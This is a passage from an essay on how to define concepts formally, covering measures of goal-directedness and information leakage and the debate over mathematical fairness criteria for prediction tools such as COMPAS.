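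The test came out of a disagreement about Shimi's work. Shimi wanted to measure how goal-directed a system is, and one of his formulas measured how far its actions fall short of the best ones for a given goal. For each step, it subtracted the value of the chosen action from the value of the best action, then divided by the value of the best action. If the best action is worth 10 and the system picks one worth 8, the shortfall is 2/10, or 0.2. Wentworth pointed out that adding a constant to every value leaves the preferences unchanged but changes the result. Adding 90 to each value makes the shortfall 2/100, or 0.02, for the same system and goal. He also asked why Shimi had used this formula rather than another, such as one with logarithms. Shimi agreed that his arguments had not singled out one formula and went back to look for arguments that would.

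Later work on goal-directedness hasn't settled the matter. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proves that its measure has several properties required of a definition, but this doesn't rule out other measures that have them too. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes conceptual and technical problems with the 2024 definition.

Entropy does have a uniqueness theorem. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon asked for a measure of uncertainty with three properties. It should change continuously with the probabilities. Among equally likely outcomes, it should grow with their number. And if you split one choice into two successive choices, the total should stay the same, with the second choice weighted by how often you have to make it. For example,

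H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3),

which works out as 1.459 = 1 + 0.459 bits. Shannon proved that only −K Σ p log p has all three properties, where the constant K just sets the unit.

Yet Shannon wrote that this theorem was "in no way necessary for the present theory" and served mainly to make his definitions plausible, and that their real justification would lie in their implications. He went on to prove, for instance, that entropy determines how far one can compress a long message. Wentworth would partly agree, because his "acid test" for a True Name is to show, with proofs and experiments, that whatever satisfies the formula also has the other properties people expect. The uniqueness test is a way of choosing which formula to put through the acid test. Shannon's success is evidence that a formula can pass both tests, but it doesn't show that passing the uniqueness test predicts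 passing the acid test.

### What the reader can compute

One of Wentworth's readers objected that mutual information ignores how hard information is to use. A hash function, for example, turns any input into a jumbled string of fixed length, and is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If you hash a random 128-bit key to 256 bits, almost every key gets its own string, so the key and the string have nearly 128 bits of mutual information. But nobody can recover the key from the string, because that would take about 2¹²⁸ guesses.

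Requiring zero mutual information between a message and its ciphertext is the same as requiring Shannon's perfect secrecy, which needs keys as long as the messages. Engineers who followed the advice in the Bell story would have to reject nearly all the encryption used today. This mistake is inconvenient when the goal is secrecy, but it becomes dangerous when the goal is to convey information. If a regulator required a machine's log to have high mutual information with what the machine did, a log encrypted with a public key would pass even if nobody held the private key.

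Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the reader into the definition. Let V be the set of prediction methods the reader can use, each of which takes the visible value y and returns a probability for every possible x. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any of these methods achieves:

H_V(X|Y) = min over f in V of E[−log f[y](x)].

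Usable information, H_V(X) − H_V(X|Y), is how much seeing Y reduces H_V(X). If V contains every possible method, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If the reader can only fit a straight line and assume a bell curve of fixed width around it, usable information equals the squared correlation multiplied by the variance of X.

Correlation is therefore the right measure for a reader who can only fit straight lines. When Y = X², the best line for predicting X from Y is flat at 0, so such a reader learns nothing about X. The fictional engineers failed because their enemy could do more than fit straight lines. The argument from bits saved seemed to have one solution because it left out the attack model. It set no limit on the reader, which amounts to assuming unlimited computing power.

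Researchers have since run into this assumption elsewhere. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) compares how neural networks represent data. It starts from mutual information but switches to usable information, partly because mutual information is hard to compute or estimate. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) go further and separate the structure that a limited reader can learn from what looks random to that reader. A file of randomly generated passwords has high entropy but almost no structure to learn. More than 75 years after Shannon's paper, people are still proposing definitions of information because they want to use the concept for things he wasn't trying to do.

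### When leakage can't be zero

Another reader objected that the radio example asks for something impossible. Any two parts of a physical device influence each other a little, so their mutual information is never exactly zero, and even if it were, no finite set of measurements could confirm it. For example, two independent fair coins, each flipped three times, can both land heads, heads, tails. The mutual information calculated from that sample is 0.918 bits, though the true value is zero.

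Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is about proxies that are badly wrong in some cases, and that small errors are harmless. Suppose a proxy is within ε of the true value for every possible plan. The plan that scores best on the proxy is overrated by at most ε, and the truly best plan is underrated by at most ε, so the chosen plan is at most 2ε worse than the best one. On confirming that a proxy is this accurate, he noted that programmers routinely write software that avoids infinite loops, even though no program can decide for every other program whether it will stop. The critic answered that programmers can read their code, while a physical device is a black box known only from samples. In practice engineers know a good deal about how their devices work, but they can still overlook an output, such as the device's vibrations. The secrets then leak through that output, even though the proof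 about the radio signal is correct.

The Bell story is fiction, but research on wiretap channels provides a real test of mutual information as a definition of secrecy. In this setting the eavesdropper has unlimited computing power but receives a noisier signal than the intended recipient. Bellare, Tessaro and Vardy (2012), in *A Cryptographic Treatment of the Wiretap Channel*, describe how the definition changed:

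- The original version, from the 1970s, required the mutual information per bit of message to approach zero as messages got longer. A scheme that sends the first 1,000 bits of a million-bit message in the open leaks only 0.001 bits per bit.
- Critics replaced it with a requirement that the total approach zero, but still for messages chosen uniformly at random. A scheme could pass while sending one particular message, say a row of zeros, unencrypted, because a random message is almost never that one. Real messages aren't random, and a voting machine might encode every "no" as a row of zeros.
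- Bellare and colleagues required the total to approach zero whatever the probabilities of the messages.

They proved that this last version is equivalent to semantic security, adapted to an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. Their proof also supports Wentworth's reply about small errors. If the mutual information is at most 0.0002 bits for every distribution of messages, no eavesdropper can tell two messages apart with an advantage above √(2 × 0.0002), or 0.02. But information theorists had the "right" quantity, mutual information, from the start and still adopted two inadequate definitions, because they also had to choose what to apply it to.

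Small leaks aren't always possible either. A password checker has to reveal something, since each rejected guess rules out a password. Designers then need to compare leaks of different sizes, and mutual information can rank them badly. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, discuss an example by Geoffrey Smith. With a random 64-bit key, it compares these two devices:

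| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| What it reveals | the whole key if it is a multiple of 8, otherwise just the number 1 | the first 9 bits of the key |
| Mutual information | about 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Adversary's chance of guessing the key | about 1/8 | 2⁻⁵⁵ |
| Maximal leakage | about 61 bits | 9 bits |

Device B has the higher mutual information, but anyone with a secret to protect would choose it. Mutual information is an average, which *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) considers appropriate for someone who uses a channel many times but not for an adversary who sees one output. Issa and colleagues propose a measure called maximal leakage. Seeing the output multiplies the adversary's chance of guessing a fact about the secret by some factor, and maximal leakage is the largest such factor for any fact, expressed in bits. In the example with X², the largest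 factor is 2, so the maximal leakage is 1 bit.

### Choosing the requirements

A uniqueness theorem proves that only one formula meets the requirements, but it can't prove that the requirements are right, so someone who doubts the definition can still doubt them. Alex Turner, who proposed a well-known impact measure, sees an advantage in moving the dispute to the requirements. People who disagree about whether a formula captures "information" can instead argue about smaller questions, such as whether they need each requirement and whether the mathematics states it correctly.

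It can still be hard to decide what properties a measure of leakage should have. Issa and colleagues require that leakage never rise when someone processes the data further, which is called the data processing inequality. This sounds obvious, because a calculation can't add facts about the outside world. But Xu and colleagues deliberately give it up, since a reader can do far more with a decrypted message than with the ciphertext. Both choices are reasonable, because Issa and colleagues want a guarantee against an adversary who may process the data in any way, while Xu and colleagues want to know what a particular reader can do now.

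Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019), in *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, argue that no single measure of leakage suits every situation. An adversary might have one guess or three, might want only part of the secret, or might pay a penalty for being wrong. They describe her aims with a function g that gives her payoff for each action and each possible secret, and measure a secret's vulnerability by the highest payoff she can expect. They prove that a measure of vulnerability is continuous and convex, two properties they consider reasonable, exactly when it has this form for some g. These properties therefore narrow the choice to a family of measures, and designers choose among them by specifying what the adversary wants.

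Different choices of g represent real differences between adversaries, so it would be a mistake to add requirements until only one formula in such a family remained, even though the family looks like an unfinished definition by the uniqueness test. Wentworth similarly allows a concept to correspond to a set of solutions, as long as it is the set people had in mind. But then applying the test requires knowing how much freedom the concept should have, which took decades to work out for the concept of information.

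### Recovering the concept from the formula

Turner adds a test that doesn't need a theorem. If you replaced the names in a formula with meaningless ones and showed it to someone who knew the concept, would they recognize it? He illustrates this with a failed definition of information gain. Suppose you are estimating the bias of a coin. As you watch more flips, you become more confident in the true answer, so you might define the information an observation o gives about a hypothesis h as the rise in your credence:

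Gain(h, o) = P(h | o) − P(h).

This fits learning a friend's address or memorizing facts for a history class. But someone who saw the formula without its name would say it describes becoming more confident, and learning something can also make you less confident. A nineteenth-century physicist who was sure of Newton's mechanics and then heard that Mercury's orbit doesn't fit the theory would, by this definition, have lost information about it. Turner argues that the definition's inventor checked only that the examples led to the formula, and never whether the formula led back to the concept.

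His counterexample is also a problem for definitions based on Shannon's entropy. *Belief in Information Flow* describes an attacker who is confident about a password, but wrong. Suppose the password is C, but he gives A a probability of 98%, and B and C 1% each. He tries A and fails, which leaves B and C equally likely. His uncertainty has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, so a measure based on reduced uncertainty shows no leak, even though his chance of guessing correctly on his next try has gone from 1% to 50%. Mutual information avoids negative values only by averaging over all the outcomes the attacker considered possible, including the one he thought most likely, in which A works.

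Turner's test would have caught the mistake in the Bell story, because someone who saw the formula for correlation without its name would think of fitting a line, not of secrets. The test is less good at catching omissions, because few people who looked at the formula for mutual information would notice that it contains no limit on computing time.

### Staying informal for longer

Shimi, who trained in theoretical computer science, describes two mistakes that he made or saw others make. The first is to rush to an ad hoc formula and then study it instead of the concept. Writing equations feels more like real work than discussing vague ideas, so researchers become attached to the first definition that lets them write some. The second is to judge a definition by mathematical standards such as sophistication, elegance and generality. He thinks that most useful definitions in alignment need only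 basic tools like graphs and probability distributions, and that an elegant model that loses a crucial detail is worse than a messy one that keeps it. Turner, by contrast, treats elegance as a sign that a formula expresses the underlying insight. The history of entropy suggests that this sign is unreliable, because the elegant formula that was right for compressing messages was wrong for protecting a password.

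Shimi collects several remedies. He suggests assuming that your formula is wrong and looking for where it fails. He tested one of his own formulas this way, by searching for cases where it barely distinguished a goal from its opposite. He also recommends listing things that do and don't fall under the concept, much as Carnap did, and building several toy models that contradict each other, so that nobody can adopt one without further thought. Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in agent foundations, told Shimi that he keeps his ideas vague until they take a formal shape on their own.

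Wentworth's remedy is to formalize the concept for one application at a time. He doesn't expect to understand a concept properly with fewer than three use cases, which should be as different as possible, and he compares this to triangulating a point on a map. Applied to information, this rule does better than his uniqueness test. Someone who considered only communication would arrive at mutual information and could support it with a theorem. If they also considered a thief with one guess at a password and a reader who can't reverse a hash, they would find that the three cases need different measures, and would start asking who the reader is and what they want.

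Waiting also has a drawback, as Shimi's own experience shows. Wentworth could find the flaw in the measure of goal-directedness because Shimi had published an exact formula, and a vaguer proposal would have been harder to refute. Shimi had posted it partly to get such feedback. He directs his warning at people with a background in mathematics or computer science, and advises philosophers and social scientists to build more formal models than they are used to.

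## The case that formal definitions leave out what matters: fairness in prediction

Some critics think no formula can capture a concept like fairness. Much of their evidence comes from tools that predict what people will do, which courts, banks and employers use in deciding whom to release, lend to or hire. Computer scientists have proposed many definitions of a fair prediction since about 2011, and they soon proved that several popular ones conflict. Researchers on school and job tests had already found this in the 1970s.

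### The main criteria

Suppose a tool predicts whether the police will arrest a defendant again within two years. Let Y be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, and let A be the defendant's group. The tool gives each defendant a risk score S and labels everyone above a cutoff high-risk, written Ŷ = 1. Four common criteria compare two groups, a and b:

- Demographic parity requires the tool to label the same share of each group high-risk: Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = a] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = b].
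- Equalized odds, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defined for machine learning, requires equal error rates: Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b] for y = 0 and y = 1. The case y = 0 equalizes the false-positive rate, which is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool labels high-risk. The case y = 1 equalizes the false-negative rate, which is the share of people with a new arrest whom it labels low-risk.
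- Calibration requires each score to mean the same thing in both groups: Pr[Y = 1 | S = s, A = a] = Pr[Y = 1 | S = s, A = b] for every s. Stricter versions also require this probability to equal the score, so that 30% of people with a score of 0.3 have a new arrest.
- Predictive parity requires the same of the label: Pr[Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a] = Pr[Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b]. This probability is the label's predictive value.

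A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom Y = 1. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) point out in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* that a tool that never made a mistake would satisfy equalized odds but fail demographic parity whenever base rates differed. They also explain why hiding people's group membership from the tool doesn't solve the problem. If the most talented people in a minority study science while those in the majority go into finance, an employer who ignores group membership and hires finance graduates will pick the minority's less talented members.

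Two other criteria concern individuals. Cynthia Dwork, one of the cryptographers who defined non-malleability, proposed individual fairness with several colleagues in 2012. It requires a tool to treat similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′).

Here M(x) gives the chance of each result for person x, D measures how much two people's chances differ, and d measures how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision. If d puts two loan applicants 0.1 apart, their chances of getting the loan can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing d. Wu and colleagues also note that a tool that gives everyone the same result, such as detaining every defendant, satisfies the definition.

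In 2017 Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness, which requires that the prediction for a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to the other group:

Pr[Ŷ_{A←a} = 1 | X = x, A = a] = Pr[Ŷ_{A←b} = 1 | X = x, A = a].

X is the other information about the person. The subscript A←b means changing the group to b, along with everything else that would have changed as a result, such as the neighborhood where the person grew up. Checking the criterion therefore requires a causal model, and people may disagree about what belonging to a group causes.

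### The COMPAS dispute

Many US courts use COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by Northpointe. Judges see its scores when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica had compared defendants' scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), reported that the scores correctly predicted reoffending 61% of the time and violent reoffending only 20% of the time.

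The charge of bias rested on error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to be labeled high-risk, as Green (2021) recounts in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to be labeled low-risk. Both disparities disadvantaged Black defendants and violated equalized odds.

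Northpointe replied that this was the wrong test, and that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. A group of academics led by Anthony Flores defended the tool because it was calibrated. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) checked these claims on ProPublica's data for 6,150 Black and white defendants. The scores were approximately calibrated, and the label satisfied predictive parity for any cutoff of 4 or more on the ten-point scale. Some critics had objected that a cutoff of 7 would be more suitable than ProPublica's 4, but the error rates were unequal at 7 too.

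Both sides had therefore measured something real, but they disagreed about which measurement was the right one for fairness. None of the measurements addressed the complaint about secrecy. Northpointe declined to share its calculations because they were proprietary, and Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* adds that defendants can rarely find out how such tools arrived at their scores.

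### Why no tool could satisfy both sides

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no system can meet a given set of formal requirements together. Chouldechova's theorem comes from counting people. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the label's predictive value, and FNR and FPR the false-negative and false-positive rates. In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest, and the tool correctly labels p(1 − FNR)N of them high-risk. For each of these there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people with the label who have no new arrest. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives

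FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same predictive value and false-negative rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. Take base rates of 50% and 25%, with a predictive value of 0.75 and a false-negative rate of 0.4 in both groups:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| New arrest | 500 | 250 |
| New arrest, labeled high-risk | 300 | 150 |
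| No new arrest | 500 | 750 |
| No new arrest, labeled high-risk | 100 | 50 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |

An innocent person in group a is three times as likely to get the label as one in group b. A designer could equalize the error rates by raising group b's false-positive rate to 20%. The tool would then wrongly label 150 people in that group, and its predictive value for them would fall to 50%. Or the designer could keep the predictive value at 75% and reduce group a's false-positive rate to 6.7%, but the tool would miss 80% of group a's reoffenders and only 40% of group b's.

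In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If predictive values and false-negative rates are equal for both groups, the formula gives Black defendants a false-positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. Much of the gap that ProPublica found would therefore appear in any tool of similar accuracy that satisfied Northpointe's criterion.

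Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about scores. They required calibration in the strict sense. They also required people who reoffend to have the same average score in both groups, which we can call u, and people who don't reoffend to have the same average score in both groups, v. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

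p = pu + (1 − p)v, or p(1 − u) = (1 − p)v.

For a base rate of 50% this gives v = 1 − u, and for 25% it gives v = (1 − u)/3. Both equations hold only if u = 1 and v = 0, which means the tool is always right. In general, the three requirements are compatible only when prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Approximate versions are compatible only when one of these conditions approximately holds.

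The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it covers human judges who estimate risk as well as software. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend a way to resolve the conflict.

### The same debate fifty years earlier

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 led people to ask whether the tests that colleges and employers used were discriminatory. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) found that between 1966 and 1976, testing researchers produced most of the fairness criteria that computer scientists later proposed.

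T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service called a test biased if a single line predicting college grades from test scores was consistently too high or too low for some group. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that this overlooked how colleges use the scores. He wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in each group. In the example above, these ratios are 400/500 and 200/250, both 0.8, so the tool passes Thorndike's test despite its very unequal false-positive rates. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed the criterion now known as equal opportunity, which requires equal false-negative rates, and Robert Linn described predictive parity. Petersen and Novick had described equalized odds by 1976.

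Richard Darlington proved in 1971 that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria conflict. He rewrote each rival definition as a required correlation between test score and group membership. Suppose later performance correlates 0.2 with group and 0.5 with test score. Cleary's criterion then requires a correlation of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and Thorndike's requires 0.2. A third criterion, close to equalized odds, requires 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, and a fourth, close to demographic parity, requires 0. Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or performance has no correlation with group. These are essentially the two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found 45 years later.

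Darlington's formulas also show something peculiar about Cleary's criterion, which lets a test correlate more strongly with group the worse it predicts performance. If the test's correlation with performance falls to 0.1, the criterion requires its correlation with group to be 2, which is impossible.

Research on these criteria stopped soon after a journal devoted an issue to them in 1976. Thorndike and Linn had both come to think that each criterion contained a value judgment that wasn't explicit in its formula. Cole later called the results "ultimately disappointing", because nobody had found a statistic that could settle whether a test was fair. Policymakers then decided without the researchers whether to rank job applicants within their own ethnic group. The US Employment Service began doing so in 1981, with no public debate, and Congress banned the practice in 1991.

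A more modest definition from the same period, which applies to single test questions, is still in use. A question is unbiased if people of equal ability are equally likely to get it right, whatever their group. In practice, test designers measure ability by the score on the whole test, so the method can't detect a bias that affects every question equally. They use the method to find suspicious questions, which people then examine and sometimes remove. It has probably lasted because nobody needs it to decide whether the whole test is fair.

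### What the formulas leave out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues make the most systematic criticism in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). Some of them are computer scientists who had proposed formal criteria themselves. The authors argue that fairness is a property of a whole institution, such as a court, and that asking whether a prediction tool is fair is a category error. They describe five "abstraction traps" that people fall into when they leave the institution out.

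The framing trap is to model only part of the system. A tool produces scores, but defendants care whether they go home, which a judge decides. Suppose a tool has a false-positive rate of 20% in each of two groups, and judges detain people labeled high-risk unless they ignore the label. If they ignore half of these labels in the first group and none in the second, they will detain 10% of the innocent people in the first group and 20% in the second. The court would be treating the groups unequally even though the tool's false-positive rates are equal.

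Selbst and colleagues use the term "formalism trap" for the assumption that mathematics can express everything fairness means. They think it can't, because fairness can depend on procedure and context and because people continue to argue about it. For example, it is illegal to fire someone because of race, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal even though the outcome is identical. Criteria based only on predictions and outcomes can't distinguish the two cases.

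The other three traps concern how people use a tool. Programmers like code they can reuse, but a definition that works in hiring may be wrong for bail. Selbst and colleagues call this the portability trap. The ripple effect trap is forgetting that a tool changes the people around it. A judge who sees a risk score at every sentencing may start to give more weight to preventing crime than to rehabilitation or deterrence, because only crime prevention comes with a number. The solutionism trap is starting from the tool and looking for a fair version of it without asking whether the court needs the tool.

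The data can also be misleading. Y records arrests, which depend on the police as well as on the defendant. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but the police catch every reoffender in group a and only half of those in group b. The recorded base rates will be 50% and 25%, as in the table above. The four group criteria give the same results whether this difference comes from the groups' behavior or from policing. Thorndike made the same objection to earlier work in 1971, saying it had assumed a perfectly reliable and unbiased measure of success.

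Green's argument is about which questions people ask. He compares the criteria with formal equality, the principle that one should judge everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision. A college that admits students strictly by grades and test scores satisfies this principle. But if Black children had worse schools, the college will reproduce that disadvantage however accurately it reads the applications. Green would reduce both the inequalities that lead to different base rates and the harm that follows from an unfavorable decision. He thinks reformers who do this can escape the impossibility theorems.

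This doesn't refute the theorems, because equal base rates are one of the exceptions they allow. Nor does it help a judge who has to decide a case today and can't wait for better schools. Green's second proposal is more immediately useful. Federal probation officers use a different risk score to decide who should get help to avoid reoffending, so a high-risk label can benefit the person who receives it. The false-positive rates may be as unequal as before, but a false positive no longer takes away an innocent person's freedom.

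Meeting a criterion can even hurt the people it is supposed to protect. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modeled a bank that lends according to credit scores. Let π(x) be the share of a group with score x, τ(x) the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) the average change in a borrower's score afterwards. The group's average score then changes by

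Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x).

Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting takes away 150. Borrowers with a 90% chance of repaying gain 52.5 points on average, while those with a 50% chance lose 37.5. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, a bank that cares only about profit will lend to people whose chance of repaying is above 80%, and those borrowers will usually benefit. If demographic parity forces the bank to lend to many people in one group with a 50% chance, that group's average score may fall.

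Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Maximizing profit never lowers the average score as long as the bank is more cautious than the borrowers' interests require. Experiments on credit scores from 2003 matched these predictions. The result depends on a simple model in which being refused a loan does no harm, and the two fairness criteria do better if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) identified other cases in which fairness constraints leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

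### The defenders' reply

Defenders of formal work can point out that Liu and colleagues found this problem with a mathematical model. People had assumed that lending to both groups at equal rates would help the poorer group, and Liu and colleagues needed a formula to show when it wouldn't.

They can make a similar argument about COMPAS. Before the theorems were proved, a reader of *Machine Bias* could reasonably have thought that Northpointe had built a bad tool and that a better one would satisfy everybody. Chouldechova's formula shows that someone has to choose between equal error rates and equal predictive value as long as base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. This choice was hard to see in the informal debate because both sides called what they wanted "fairness". Replacing the tool with human judges wouldn't remove the conflict, but would make it harder to see, since judges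 don't usually write down probabilities.

The theorems don't determine which criterion to choose, but they direct attention to the consequences of errors. Selbst and colleagues discuss the choice in terms of those consequences. A company that screens résumés may not mind false positives, because an interview will catch them, while in criminal justice a false positive can keep an innocent person in jail.

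People also appear to disagree about fairness when no formula is involved. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,193 participants in total. Participants of every political leaning, race and gender approved of algorithms that ignored group membership and disapproved of those that favored historically privileged groups. They disagreed about algorithms that favored historically marginalized groups. In hiring, liberals rated these as highly as the algorithms that ignored group membership, while conservatives rated them as poorly as those that favored privileged groups. In bail decisions, the disagreement was between racial minorities and the dominant racial group.

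These results support the defenders' claim that the conflict existed before the mathematics. They also support the critics, because Lima and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalized, and no criterion based on error rates or calibration covers that question.

The history of testing also weakens the defenders' case. Darlington had proved in 1971 that the conflict existed, and Thorndike and Linn had said it was about values. Forty-five years later, a company and a newsroom still each treated one side of the conflict as the obvious meaning of fairness.

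### Calibrated scores with equal errors

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) showed in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates. The common summary of the theorems, that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible, is therefore too strong. Kleinberg and colleagues had applied both kinds of requirement to the score, and Chouldechova had applied both to the label, whereas Reich and Vijaykumar require calibration of the score and equal error rates of the label.

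The earlier example, with base rates of 50% and 25%, shows how this works. Suppose a tool has a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 40% in both groups. In group a, 75% of the people it labels high-risk reoffend, as do 33% of the others. In group b, the figures are 50% and 14%. If each person's score is the percentage for their group and label, the scores are calibrated, because 75% of the people with a score of 75% reoffend, and so on. If judges then detain everyone with a score above 40%, whatever their group, each error rate will be the same in both groups.

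This construction works only if the cutoff falls between the high and low scores in both groups. With a cutoff of 60%, judges would detain nobody in group b. Reich and Vijaykumar worked out exactly when suitable scores exist, and showed that better data makes them easier to find. They also showed that their method could equalize COMPAS's error rates while keeping its scores calibrated.

Northpointe could still object that predictive parity fails, because a detained person in group a has a 75% risk of reoffending and one in group b has a 50% risk. Equalizing error rates also usually requires giving up some accuracy. Still, although the proofs were correct, people were wrong to cite the theorems as proof that COMPAS could not have had both calibrated scores and equal error rates.

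### A theorem about every checklist

A practitioner might respond to all this by testing a tool against many criteria. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove that no finite checklist can certify that a tool is fair. Many criteria take some quantity c and require its average to be the same in both groups:

E[c(X) | A = a] − E[c(X) | A = b] = 0.

For demographic parity, c is 1 if the tool labels a person high-risk and 0 if it doesn't. According to the theorem, if the two groups' data differ at all, a tool that passes every criterion on a finite list of this kind will fail another criterion of the same kind.

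For example, suppose everyone in group a earns $50,000, while half of group b earns $20,000 and the other half $80,000. The groups have the same average income but different averages of squared income. You could add a criterion that compares averages of squares to the list, but two other groups might match on both averages and differ on the average of cubes. The general proof represents the difference between the groups as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A tool passes a criterion if the criterion's direction is at right angles to the arrow. A finite list covers only finitely many dimensions, so the arrow can be at right angles to every direction on the list and still have nonzero length. The arrow's direction then gives a criterion that the tool fails.

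Wentworth's fictional engineers could replace their endless list of correlation tests with a single requirement, zero mutual information, which defines secrecy completely and which some systems can meet. Complete lists of fairness criteria instead lead to three different requirements: across the two groups, scores must have the same distribution, the same distribution among people with the same outcome, or the same meaning. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, no useful score satisfies any two of these requirements unless it predicts perfectly.

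The theorem is weaker than its slogan, however, because it counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, including differences that nobody minds. If one group drinks more tea, some criterion detects this, and the proof treats that criterion the same as one that detects wrongful detentions. The theorem therefore shows that a finite checklist can't rule out every difference, but not whether a short list could cover the differences that matter in a particular court. Matsui Smola and Smola also find that, under standard assumptions about the data, the largest difference a well-chosen checklist could miss shrinks as the list grows.

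### What changed in law, audits and practice

Lawyers were comparing groups numerically long before COMPAS. Under a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a hiring test is suspect if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of another's. Selbst and colleagues stress that this is only the first step. The employer can then argue that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicant can reply that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminates less. Computer scientists who turned the guideline into a fairness criterion included the four-fifths threshold but not these arguments.

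Auditors have often done the same. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the standard practice as picking one criterion, calculating a number and comparing it with a fixed threshold such as four-fifths. This can mislead because the threshold ignores group size. If a tool selects half of all applicants and treats everyone alike, a group of ten will still have three or fewer selected about 17% of the time, and so fail the test by chance. If it selects 50% of one group of 10,000 and 42.5% of another the same size, the difference is too large to be chance, yet the tool passes. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that account for group size.

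Demographic parity has influenced rules the most, partly because auditors can check it without knowing whether the predictions were correct. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) says that many legal and professional frameworks use it. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in 2023, required employers who screen applicants with automated tools to publish selection rates by group.

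Bargh and colleagues want authorities to compare base rates before relying on this criterion. In their example, 10% of young mortgage applicants and 33% of older ones would repay on time. A bank that approved exactly these people would fail the four-fifths test badly. A bank that approved 30% of each group at random would satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds, even though its decisions would be unrelated to who would repay.

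US law also limits what designers can do about the conflict, because, as Green notes, it would generally forbid tools that give up calibration to achieve another kind of fairness. Calibration is also the criterion that machine learning tools usually satisfy without special effort, so Northpointe's defenders showed little by pointing out that COMPAS met it.

The worst documented harms are hard to blame on formal definitions of fairness. Baumann lists several, including Australia's robodebt system, which miscalculated how much welfare recipients owed, and a Dutch system that led officials to wrongly accuse low-income and minority families of childcare benefit fraud. Nobody has shown that these agencies caused the harm by choosing the wrong fairness criterion. An early comparison of the Dutch system's error rates across groups, like the one ProPublica did for COMPAS, might have helped the people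 affected.

The criteria mislead when people take passing one as proof that a tool is fair. Selbst and colleagues describe designers who redefine the problem as one they already know how to solve, then announce that they have solved it. The formulas make this mistake easier because they take the outcome, Y, as given and look the same in every setting. American hospitals used an algorithm to find patients who needed extra care, but it predicted their medical costs instead of their health. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They had in effect tested the algorithm for calibration with illness instead of cost as the outcome, and the formula worked well once someone had asked what the hospitals were trying to predict.

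## The case for observing systems first: theorems about power-seeking

Obermeyer's team found the flaw in the hospital algorithm by comparing its scores with how ill the patients were. Some researchers think work on AI agents should also start with observation. They doubt that concepts such as "goal" and "power" will fit the systems people end up building. If the concepts don't fit, defining them carefully will be of little use.

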